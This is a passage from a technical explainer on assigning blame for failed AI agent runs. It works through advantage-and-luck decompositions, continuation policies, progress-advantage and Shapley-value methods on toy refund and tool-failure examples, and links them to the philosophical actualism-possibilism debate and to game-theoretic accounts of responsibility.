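$$y - V^c(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\underbrace{\big[Q^c(s_t,a_t) - V^c(s_t)\big]}_{\text{advantage}} + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\underbrace{\big[r_t + V^c(s_{t+1}) - Q^c(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{luck}}.$$

The action value $Q^c(s_t,a_t)$ is the average of $r_t + V^c(s_{t+1})$ over all possible outcomes of the action. The luck term is therefore how much better or worse the actual outcome was than average. It is zero if nothing is random.

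Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive a version of the identity that gives later rewards less weight. They treat chance as a second agent, "nature", which picks the next state after each action, so the luck terms are nature's advantages. In their example, two people choose lottery numbers and one of them wins. All numbers are equally good choices, so the winner's choice has zero advantage and the whole prize is due to luck.

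The derivation doesn't require the agent to have followed $c$. We can judge any run by any continuation policy $c$, comparing the run's score with $V^c(s_0)$, the average score of $c$ from the same start. Changing $c$ changes both the size of the shortfall and how we divide it between the steps. Murphy's formula for a patient's record, with its terms for regrets and luck, is the case where $c$ is the best treatment policy.

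It also doesn't require correct values. If an investigator replaces $V^c$ and $Q^c$ with bad estimates, the two sums still add up to $y$ minus the estimated starting value, so the fact that the scores add up is no evidence that any of them is right.

If we average the identity over many runs by an agent with policy $\pi$, the luck terms vanish:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^{c}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} A^{c}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

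This is the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves it with the same cancelling sum. When $c$ is the optimal policy, the agent's average shortfall equals the sum of its average regrets in the states the agent reaches. A developer can use this to find which kinds of step contribute most to the shortfall.

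### The refund run against each standard

In the refund run, the agent skipped the document, guessed the amount and scored 0. The agent's actions fully determine the outcome in this example, so the two advantages must add up to 0 minus the starting value.

| Continuation policy | Starting value | Advantage of skipping | Advantage of guessing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
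| recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| optimal | 10 | −4 | −6 | −10 |
| default | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

The default policy would have skipped the document as well, so only the guess falls below that standard.

Recorded continuation replaces each recorded action with itself, so every advantage is zero in every run and the rest of the outcome counts as luck. To use it for attribution, an investigator has to take a replacement action from another source.

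### Advantage finds departures from habit

The zeros in the top row have a different cause. If an agent always takes the same action in a state, the value of the state under its own policy is just the value of that action:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = Q^{\pi}(s, \pi(s)), \qquad \text{so}\qquad A^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) = 0.$$

An agent that always takes the same action in a given state therefore has zero advantage under its own policy at every step of every run, however badly it acts, because these advantages only reflect departures from its usual behavior.

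The effect is gradual. Suppose that after skipping, an agent either guesses, for a return of 0, or asks a colleague, for a return of 6. Suppose also that it guessed in the recorded run.

| How often the agent guesses | Value of the state | Own-policy advantage of the guess | Optimal advantage of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7 | −5.7 | −6 |
| 50% | 3 | −3 | −6 |
| 95% | 0.3 | −0.3 | −6 |
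| 100% | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The guess loses the shop the same 6 points each time, but the more habitually the agent guesses, the less negative the guess's advantage is under the agent's own policy. The determined assassin's degree of responsibility fell for a similar reason.

This is not a problem for training, which makes some of the agent's own choices more likely and others less likely. If the agent has only one choice, there is nothing to compare. For assigning blame, own-policy advantages are useful mainly when an agent that usually does well has done something unusual.

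Old logs can't supply the missing information either. Pan and Schölkopf estimate the values, advantages and luck terms together by fitting them to recorded runs, which may come from any policy. But the solution is guaranteed to be unique only if every possible action and event has some chance of appearing in the records. A shop whose agents have always skipped the document has no records of what happens after an agent reads it. The method also needs a learned model of how the environment responds. Pan and Schölkopf tested it for training agents on simplified Atari games, not for assigning blame.

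### A bad choice and a bad draw

We can add luck to the refund example. The agent still always skips the document, but then guesses or asks a colleague with equal probability. Guessing now earns 4 or 0, also with equal probability, while asking still earns 6. In the recorded run, the agent guessed and got 0.

Under the agent's own policy, a guess is worth 2 on average. The state after skipping is worth 4, halfway between 2 and 6, and so is the start, because the agent always skips. The run therefore fell 4 points short:

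$$\underbrace{0 - 4}_{\text{shortfall}} = \underbrace{0}_{\text{skipping}} + \underbrace{(2 - 4)}_{\text{guessing}} + \underbrace{(0 - 2)}_{\text{bad draw}}.$$

If the guess had scored 4, the luck term would have been +2 and the run would have ended at its starting value. Someone who looked only at the outcome would see nothing wrong, but the choice to guess would still have an advantage of −2. Under optimal continuation, the run that scored 0 loses 4 points from skipping, 4 from guessing and 2 from bad luck.

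The luck term is the same under both standards only because no decision follows the draw. In general, the luck term also depends on the continuation policy. Suppose a tool fails on one call in ten, a retry always works, and the agent never retries. In the recorded run, the tool fails, the agent gives up, and the task scores 0 instead of 1.

| Continuation policy | Value before the call | Luck when the tool fails | Advantage of giving up |
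|---|---|---|---|
| own policy | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| optimal | 1 | 0 | −1 |

This agent was unlucky if we assume it follows its own policy after the tool failure, but if we assume it follows the optimal policy, the failure was harmless and the agent's reaction to it caused the whole loss. A report that a failure was "mostly bad luck" therefore needs to name the continuation policy.

### Why the best-alternative gaps need not add up

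We could look for bad habits while still letting the agent continue under its own policy, by comparing each recorded action with the best alternative:

$$\text{gap}_t = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s_t,a) - Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t).$$

For the original refund run, the gaps equal the earlier charges of 5 and 6. Unlike the own-policy advantages, they show that both habits are bad, but their sum does not equal the run's shortfall under any of the four continuations.

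The sum fails because the second comparison doesn't start at the value where the first one ends. The first ends at 0, the value of the state after skipping if the agent then guesses as usual. The second starts at 6, the value of the same state if the agent asks a colleague. In the identity, each comparison starts at the value where the previous one ended (apart from luck), so the intermediate values cancel.

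The gaps can also be too small. Suppose the shop has nobody to take over the case and no colleague to ask. If the agent reads the document, it still fills in the old template, so reading gains nothing. If it skips the document, it can only guess afterwards. Both gaps are 0, although an agent that read the document and applied it would have scored 10. Each gap measures the effect of changing one action, but the agent has to change both habits together to improve its score.

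Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same in teams, where such gaps can add up to very little if success requires coordination. They also proved a limit on methods that assign blame that always adds up to exactly the shortfall, treat equal contributors equally and give no blame to members who make no difference. Under any such method, a member can sometimes receive more blame for switching to a policy that performs at least as well. The proof covers team members, not steps in one agent's run.

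### An advantage without any replays

Calculating an advantage normally requires a simulator, a trained estimator or many reruns. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates one, called the progress advantage, from the probabilities that two versions of the same language model assign to a recorded text.

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each state, training looks for the policy that maximizes

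$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\,Q(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution raises the probability of actions with a high value and lowers the others:

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - \beta\log Z(s).$$

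If we substitute this into the first formula, every bracket equals $\beta\log Z(s)$, which is therefore the state's value, $V(s)$. The right-hand side is then $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, an advantage. For example, if training raised an action's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, its advantage is about $0.7\beta$. If training lowered it from 0.3 to 0.03, the advantage is about $-2.3\beta$. We rarely know $\beta$, but it scales all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which step scores lowest.

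The continuation policy is the trained model, which the proof assumes is optimal for its training reward minus the penalty. "Optimal" therefore refers to whatever the developer rewarded, which may be quite different from the task in the log. Unlike the ordinary optimal advantage, the score can be positive, because the penalty lowers the state value. A bad habit scores zero if training left it unchanged and above zero if training reinforced it.

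Oh and colleagues tested the method on the 184 failed runs of Who&When. They scored every token (a word or part of a word) in each log, combined the scores for each step, and blamed the step with the lowest combined score. The agents that produced the runs used GPT-4o, but the scores came from much smaller models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base version. The researchers therefore judged GPT-4o's actions by a weaker model's standard.

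On the runs from the hand-built agent system, the method came close to AgenTracer, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained specifically for this task. That is impressive for a score that needs no labels or reruns, though locating the right step remained difficult for every method compared.

Two choices by Oh and colleagues limit what we can conclude. They cut long logs to 16,384 tokens by removing the beginning, so the method can't attribute a failure to a step in the removed part. They also chose the best way of combining token scores for each task. When they instead fixed one way in advance for predicting whether whole runs would succeed, the method's average rank among eight methods worsened from 1.62 to 3.75.

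The lowest-scoring step may also be the wrong one to compare with the labels, which are supposed to mark the earliest decisive mistake. In the refund run, the guess has the lowest optimal advantage, but Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition selects the skip, so the two would not match even if the advantages were estimated perfectly.

The theory also assumes that training reached the optimum and that we have the exact reference policy. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check the first assumption, and that most developers don't release the earlier versions needed for the second. To measure the effect of a wrong reference, Oh and colleagues trained their own small model on two puzzle games, sampled 128 runs from each of 64 starting positions, and used the progress advantage to choose one run per position.

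In Sokoban, where moves always work as intended, the chosen run succeeded every time with the true reference. With the base model as a substitute, the method beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended 80 per cent of the time, both references helped about equally, but the results stayed far below those of the best possible choice. This fits the identity, because runs from the same start differ only in their advantages when luck plays no part. In FrozenLake, chance can make two runs with equally good actions end differently.

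### Separating skill from luck with Shapley values

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) keep the replays but change the comparison. They object that the advantage averages over all possible continuations, so it doesn't describe the particular run, and that it leaves out what an action could achieve if combined with different actions at other steps.

Their method repeatedly picks a random set of steps and replays the run with different actions there:

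- At the picked steps, a baseline policy chooses the action.
- At the other steps, the recorded action stays as long as the replay is in the recorded state. Otherwise the agent's own policy chooses.
- If both the state and the action match the record, the recorded result stays too. Otherwise the simulator draws a new one.

The replay follows the recorded actions while the record still fits and the agent's own policy afterwards, so it never uses a recorded action in a state where that action is impossible. The Shapley value then divides the difference between the recorded outcome and the average outcome of using the baseline at every step.

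In the refund run, with the optimal policy as baseline, replacing only the skip gains nothing, because the agent reads the document but still uses its template. Replacing only the guess gains 6, and replacing both gains 10. The Shapley values are −2 for skipping and −8 for guessing, compared with optimal advantages of −4 and −6. With the agent's own policy as baseline, both Shapley values are 0, so they also miss fixed habits.

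Li and colleagues illustrate the role of luck with a choice between two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines it, whatever the agent does. Suppose there are only two decisions, the branch and the last action, and the agent makes both at random, which is also the baseline. Their replay rule then gives these credits:

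| Recorded run | Advantage: branch | Advantage: last action | Luck term | Shapley: branch | Shapley: last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill branch, reward 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| luck branch, reward 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| luck branch, reward 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 |

Both branches are worth 0.5 to an agent that acts at random, so choosing either one has zero advantage. The Shapley value gives the choice of the skill branch some credit because that choice made the successful last action possible. On the luck branch, the credits for both actions average zero over the two results of the coin toss. On average, then, the method separates skill from luck, as Li and colleagues intend.

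In a single run it can fail to do so. The last action on the luck branch has no effect, yet it gets credit when the coin toss goes well and blame when it goes badly. This happens because the replay tosses the coin again whenever the last action changes. Li and colleagues assume that chance events after different actions are independent, so the record contains no information about how the toss would have gone after the other action. The errors cancel over many training runs, but not when assigning blame for a single run. The plain advantage, with its separate luck term, gets this case right.

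The credits also depend on the choice of baseline. Li and colleagues computed them for a perfect 13-step run through a small grid world, where the agent must collect a key, unlock a door and reach the goal. With a random baseline, nearly every step gets similar credit, since a random agent would probably go wrong at any of them. With a baseline that can navigate but can't use the key, the steps after the door get almost no credit. The credit is shared among picking up the key, opening the door and the steps in the first room that the baseline couldn't reproduce.

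Most of their experiments measure how fast agents learn from the credits, so they provide only indirect evidence about blame. In one experiment, only the first of 100 actions matters and heavy noise obscures the rewards. Agents trained with the Shapley credits learned the right action in all runs, compared with about 58 per cent of runs for REINFORCE and 5 per cent for PPO, two standard training methods. On the skill-and-luck task without added noise, several older methods did as well or better.

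The method needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, and computing one set of credits takes many replays. For the 13-step run, Li and colleagues used 4,096 random sets of steps. The grid world has only 400 states, so a replay can easily return to a recorded state. For a language-model agent whose state is the whole message history, a replay that changes a single word never returns to a recorded state, and the agent's own policy chooses every later action except at the picked steps.

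## Should an agent be judged by what it would have done next, or by what it could have done?

We can calculate a verdict under any continuation policy, but that doesn't settle which policy is fair to judge by. Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about a closely related question, whether people's obligations depend on what they would do later or on what they could do.

Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith devised the original case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published a well-known version in 1986. In that version, an editor asks Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write the review. If he declines, the editor will find someone less suitable. The scores below are invented.

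| Now | Later | Score |
|---|---|---|
| accept | write the review | 10 |
| accept | put it off | 0 |
| decline | someone else writes it | 6 |

Actualists say that Procrastinate should decline, because the outcome would be better if he declined than if he accepted. Possibilists say that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that the two sides can agree on all the facts. If he accepted, nothing would stop him from writing the review, but he wouldn't write it.

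In action-value notation, actualists compare $Q^{\pi}(\text{accept}) = 0$ with $Q^{\pi}(\text{decline}) = 6$, and possibilists compare $Q^{*}(\text{accept}) = 10$ with $Q^{*}(\text{decline}) = 6$. They would also disagree about the refund agent. An actualist would say it should hand the case over because it would misuse the document, while a possibilist would say it should read the document and apply it.

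Philosophers usually assume there is a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do. If he would instead write the review with probability $p$, accepting is worth $10p$ on average, which is better than declining only if $p$ is above 0.6. *Probabilism* develops a separate position for people whose future choices are still open in this way.

### Can a bad habit be an excuse?

Possibilists object that actualism lets people off too easily. It implies that Procrastinate has no duty to accept the invitation just because he is unreliable, while a conscientious colleague would have a duty to accept the same invitation. The determined assassin similarly reduced his responsibility by having a worse policy.

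The encyclopedia gives a more extreme case. If a murderer kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow, but if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today, even though he could easily refrain on both days.

Actualists reply that accepting the review is part of the worst course of action as well as the best, and the worst is the one Procrastinate would actually follow. Possibilists can therefore tell people to take a step that leads to disaster. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman describe a woman who can go to her former partner's wedding and stay sober, but who would get drunk if she went and kill three pedestrians on the drive home. Possibilists hold that she ought to accept the invitation, however bad the consequences.

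Possibilists usually answer by separating unconditional from conditional obligations. Someone who could go out and stay sober, but would drink if she went, has an unconditional obligation to go and stay sober. Given that she would drink, she ought to stay at home. A friend who knows her well should also advise her to stay at home, but in Fred Feldman's view this doesn't show that she ought to. The best advice can be false, as when lives depend on a child turning right and we should say "left" because the child always does the opposite of what we say.

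This saves possibilism but has a drawback, because anyone who has to decide only her next step needs the conditional answer. Christopher Woodard makes a similar point about self-interest, using the example of someone who is afraid of flying and would buy a plane ticket but never board the plane. He finds it hard to believe that her not boarding is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket, and sees no reason why morality should differ from prudence here. Michael Zimmerman agrees that morality and prudence should match, but concludes that she should buy the ticket and board, because boarding is under her control.

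Possibilists can also excuse a vice. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Andy can play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, or read some moral philosophy tonight and give the money tomorrow. The two plans are equally good, so possibilists permit either. But Andy would give the money only if he did the reading first. Actualists tell him to read, and if he does, he will give the money.

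### One changed step or two?

Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they thought that Procrastinate ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their defence, which is that Procrastinate ought to say no only because he would not write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, that would not be true and he would no longer be obliged to say no, so he can meet all his obligations.

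They have to give up the attractive rule of logic that someone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A. On their view, Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but it is not the case that he ought to accept.

The two answers come from comparing different sets of options. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes the view that the right set "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to". Saying no is the best single act, while saying yes and writing is the best pair of acts. In a replay, the first corresponds to changing one step and the second to changing two, with the agent's own policy choosing every step after that.

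Critics point out that this approach can make a poor option look obligatory. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, in order from best to worst, and that if he didn't gamble, he would kill. Gambling is then better than not gambling, so on this approach he ought to gamble, although going to work would be better. Jackson and Pargetter can answer that he also ought to go to work, if we compare all three options. Replays that compare an action with whatever the agent would otherwise have done, as Bogdan and colleagues do with sentences, have a similar problem. They can make a mediocre step look valuable if the agent's usual alternative is terrible.

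### What the agent can make sure of now

Smith saw that actualists also have trouble with simultaneous acts. A driver is behind a slow truck in a tunnel. Her best option is to stay in her lane and keep her speed. Changing lanes is illegal and disrupts traffic, though it disrupts traffic less if she accelerates. If she accelerates without changing lanes, she hits the truck.

In fact, she changes lanes without accelerating. She ought to stay in her lane if we take her speed as given, and to accelerate if we take the lane change as given. If she does both, she hits the truck. Smith concluded that we have to evaluate everything the driver does at one moment together, because she controls all of it at that moment. An investigator can make the same mistake by separately correcting two settings in one tool call.

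This suggests a position between actualism and possibilism that treats as fixed only what the agent cannot now control. Douglas Portmore's version, securitism, holds that an agent ought to follow the best securable course of action. A course is securable if the agent would carry it out after forming the right intentions now, and those intentions have to come with reasonable attitudes. If someone could avoid eating pizza tonight only by irrationally believing that his life depended on it, avoiding pizza is not securable.

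Whether Procrastinate should accept then depends on why he would fail to write. Securitists say that he should accept if sincerely resolving today to write would get him to do it, even if he would otherwise accept with no intention of writing. If no resolution he could make today would get him to write, they say that he should decline. Portmore, in *Opting for the Best*, treats the agent's predictable future misbehaviour as one of several things we must decide whether to hold fixed.

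In a replay, we could test this by including a plan in the replacement action and then letting the agent continue under its own policy. For the refund agent, the plan at step 1 would be to apply the document and ignore its old template. If the agent then did so, it should have read the document; otherwise, it should have handed the case over. It may well not follow the plan, since the handwritten second thoughts that Macar and colleagues inserted hardly changed what their models did.

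Possibilists object to securitism for the same reason they object to actualism. If Procrastinate is so unreliable that even a sincere resolution wouldn't make him follow through, securitism excuses him too.

Another problem is that securitists can issue an obligation that they will certainly take back. Cohen and Timmerman illustrate it with another version of the wedding case:

| Invitation | Later | Value |
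|---|---|---|
| accept | stay sober | +20 |
| accept | get drunk | −20 |
| decline | work on a paper | +15 |
| decline | play video games | +5 |

Suppose that, whatever the woman resolves today, she would get drunk if she accepted and play video games if she declined. The best course she can secure today is therefore to decline and play games, so today she ought to play games this evening. But once she is at home, she can easily secure an evening of work, so she ought to work. Her obligation has changed even though she has done nothing wrong in the meantime.

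Jacob Ross, who described this problem in 2012, proposed a more complicated version of securitism to avoid it. Cohen and Timmerman argue that his version has the same problem. Possibilists avoid it because, as long as she can still go to the wedding and stay sober, they tell her to do so.

The best-alternative gaps from the refund run involve a similar reversal, because the guess is taken as given at step 1 but counted as a mistake at step 2.

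### Two meanings of "ought"

In *Moral Obligations* (2016), Timmerman and Cohen argue that each side is right about a different "ought". One requires the best the agent could do, while the other takes the agent's failings into account. In an article for general readers, they call the second "ought" practical and accept that, in this sense, someone can be required to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later. Procrastinate should then decline in the practical sense, but he still falls short of what morality requires of him. Timmerman and Cohen offer two versions of the view, Dual Obligations Hybridism and Single Obligation Hybridism, whose names suggest that they differ over how many of the two "oughts" are obligations.

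Michael McKinsey had already proposed a scale of obligations in 1979. Suppose Ben can press one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people, or press none. If he presses the button that kills three, he violates three obligations: to press none, failing that to press the button that kills one, and failing that to press the button that kills two. If he presses the button that kills two, he violates only the first two obligations. He therefore does less wrong by choosing the lesser evil, although he should have pressed none.

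The encyclopedia entry reports no consensus among philosophers. Timmerman and Cohen, who wrote it, are not neutral in this debate, but they give their own view little space.

### An obligation is not yet a verdict of blame

For the agent's own later actions, actualism corresponds to own-policy continuation and possibilism to optimal continuation. Recorded and default continuation have no obvious counterpart in the dispute. The correspondence is also imperfect because the philosophers are asking what someone ought to do, while an investigator wants to know who is to blame for what has already happened.

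The obligations in this debate are usually objective, meaning they depend on all the relevant facts, including facts the agent doesn't know. In this sense, a doctor ought not to give a drug to a patient who is allergic to it, even if she has no way of knowing about the allergy, though few people would blame her for doing so.

Someone can also do what he ought and still deserve criticism. Cohen and Timmerman object that an actualist would have to exempt Procrastinate from criticism once he declined. They note that this follows only if we combine actualism with some widely accepted assumptions about blame. An actualist could drop those assumptions and say that Procrastinate was right to decline, given his unreliability, but is to blame for being unreliable.

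Now suppose that Procrastinate accepts and never writes the review. Both sides agree that after accepting, he ought to have written it. They disagree only about the acceptance. If we measure each mistake by the points it lost, we get:

| | Accepting | Not writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| own policy (actualist) | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| optimal (possibilist) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

As in the refund run, the own-policy charges add up to more than the shortfall, which is a reason not to read them as shares of the blame. It is not an objection to actualism as a theory of obligation, because actualists never claimed that the charges would add up to the shortfall.

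### Responsible for what one could have prevented

Procrastinate's case involves only one person's future conduct. When several people act, we also need to assume something about everyone else's later moves. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, make these assumptions explicit. They describe a run as a game in which players move in turn, chance may also make moves, and players may not know everything that has happened. A player's strategy is what this reference calls a policy. They give two definitions of responsibility for a bad outcome that has already occurred:

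- *Strategic responsibility*: at some point in the run, the player had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did, and the player knew enough at that point to rely on it.
- *Causal responsibility*: the player had a different strategy that would have prevented the outcome, given the strategies the others were actually following and the chance events that occurred.

Both definitions also apply to groups of players, provided that no smaller part of the group would have been enough. If $y = 1$ means that the bad outcome does not happen, and $s$ is a point in the run at which the player knew the situation, the conditions are

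$$\text{strategic: } \max_{\text{own}}\ \min_{\text{others, chance}} y = 1 \text{ from } s, \qquad\qquad \text{causal: } \max_{\text{own}}\ y(\text{own}, \pi_{\text{others}}) = 1 \text{ with the recorded luck}.$$

Under both definitions, we choose the best available later moves for the player being judged, so Baier and colleagues side with the possibilists about that player. The assassin who would have tried again is responsible because he could have refrained both times. Under strategic responsibility, we assume everyone else makes the worst possible moves, while under causal responsibility we let them follow their own policies. Baier and colleagues prove that if there is no randomness, causal responsibility is equivalent to the but-for test.

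One of their examples is a game with three guards and a prisoner:

1. Guard 1 decides whether to load a gun.
2. Guard 2 decides whether to fire that gun, without knowing whether it is loaded.
3. Guard 3, who has seen everything, decides whether to fire another gun, which is already loaded.

In the recorded run, guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 doesn't fire, and guard 3 shoots the prisoner dead.

Guard 3 is strategically responsible because he could have held his fire, and nobody else could have killed the prisoner after that. Guard 1 is not, because leaving the gun unloaded would not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, since Guard 3 might still have shot him. Guard 2 did all he could by not firing.

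To judge causal responsibility, we need to know what guard 3 would have done if guard 1 had left the gun unloaded. Perhaps he would have fired anyway. Or perhaps he is a junior guard who fired only to finish what the others had started, and would otherwise have done nothing.

| If guard 1 had not loaded the gun | Strategically responsible | Causally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| guard 3 would still have fired | guard 3 | guard 3 |
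| guard 3 would have held his fire | guard 3 | guards 1 and 3, half each |

The halves are Shapley values. Either guard alone could have saved the prisoner, so they share the responsibility equally. An investigator who knows the rules of the game can determine who is strategically responsible from the record of this run alone, but needs guard 3's policy to decide whether guard 1 is causally responsible.

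Assigning strategic responsibility has the advantage of not requiring anyone's policy, but under its worst-case assumption, responsibility tends to fall only on the last person who could have prevented the outcome. Suppose three accident victims need help and four bystanders pass by in turn, each able to save one victim. The first and third help, the second and fourth don't, and a victim dies. Only the fourth is strategically responsible, because the second couldn't have been sure that enough of the others would help.

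Causal responsibility can instead give someone a larger share for influencing others. Suppose that only the first bystander helps, and that the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third could then have saved everyone alone, but the second and fourth could have done so only together. The third bystander's share is therefore 2/3, and the second and fourth get 1/6 each. If nobody's decision had depended on anyone else's, all three would have had 1/3.

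Requiring a guarantee causes more trouble when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose an agent can't complete a task without some risk of losing data, and skipping a safety check raises that risk from 1 to 99 per cent. Once the agent has started, no strategy rules out the loss, so the agent is not strategically responsible for skipping the check. A definition for such cases would have to compare probabilities, as the advantage and regret do.

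Baier and colleagues also avoid the word "blameworthiness", because their definitions leave out values and intentions. Their shares divide responsibility among the players in one game and are not meant for comparing different runs. For example, two guards may each have a share of one half whether the outcome was a death or a broken window.

### Steps as players

In later work, Baier and other colleagues asked which states of a system, rather than which players, are responsible for a failure. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) deals with systems made of separate components, and *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) covers a wider range of goals than avoiding a bad state. For any set of states, one player chooses the actions in those states and tries to reach the goal. Outside the set, states on the recorded run keep their recorded actions, and an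 opponent controls the rest. Keeping the recorded actions in this way is called "engraving" the run. The Shapley value then divides the responsibility among the states.

We can apply this to the refund run, with a score of at least 6 as the goal. Changing only the action after skipping is enough, because the agent can ask a colleague. Changing only the action at the start isn't enough, because handing the case over scores 5, and if the agent reads the document instead, the opponent makes it use the old template. If we can also choose the action after reading, the agent applies the policy and scores 10.

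| State | Opponent chooses after reading | Best choice after reading |
|---|---|---|
| start, where the agent skipped the document | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| after skipping, where it guessed | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| after reading, which it never reached | 1/6 | 0 |

In the middle column, a sixth of the responsibility goes to a state the run never visited, because reading would have been worthwhile only if the agent had chosen well there. If we instead assume the agent would have chosen well after reading, the share for skipping the document triples.
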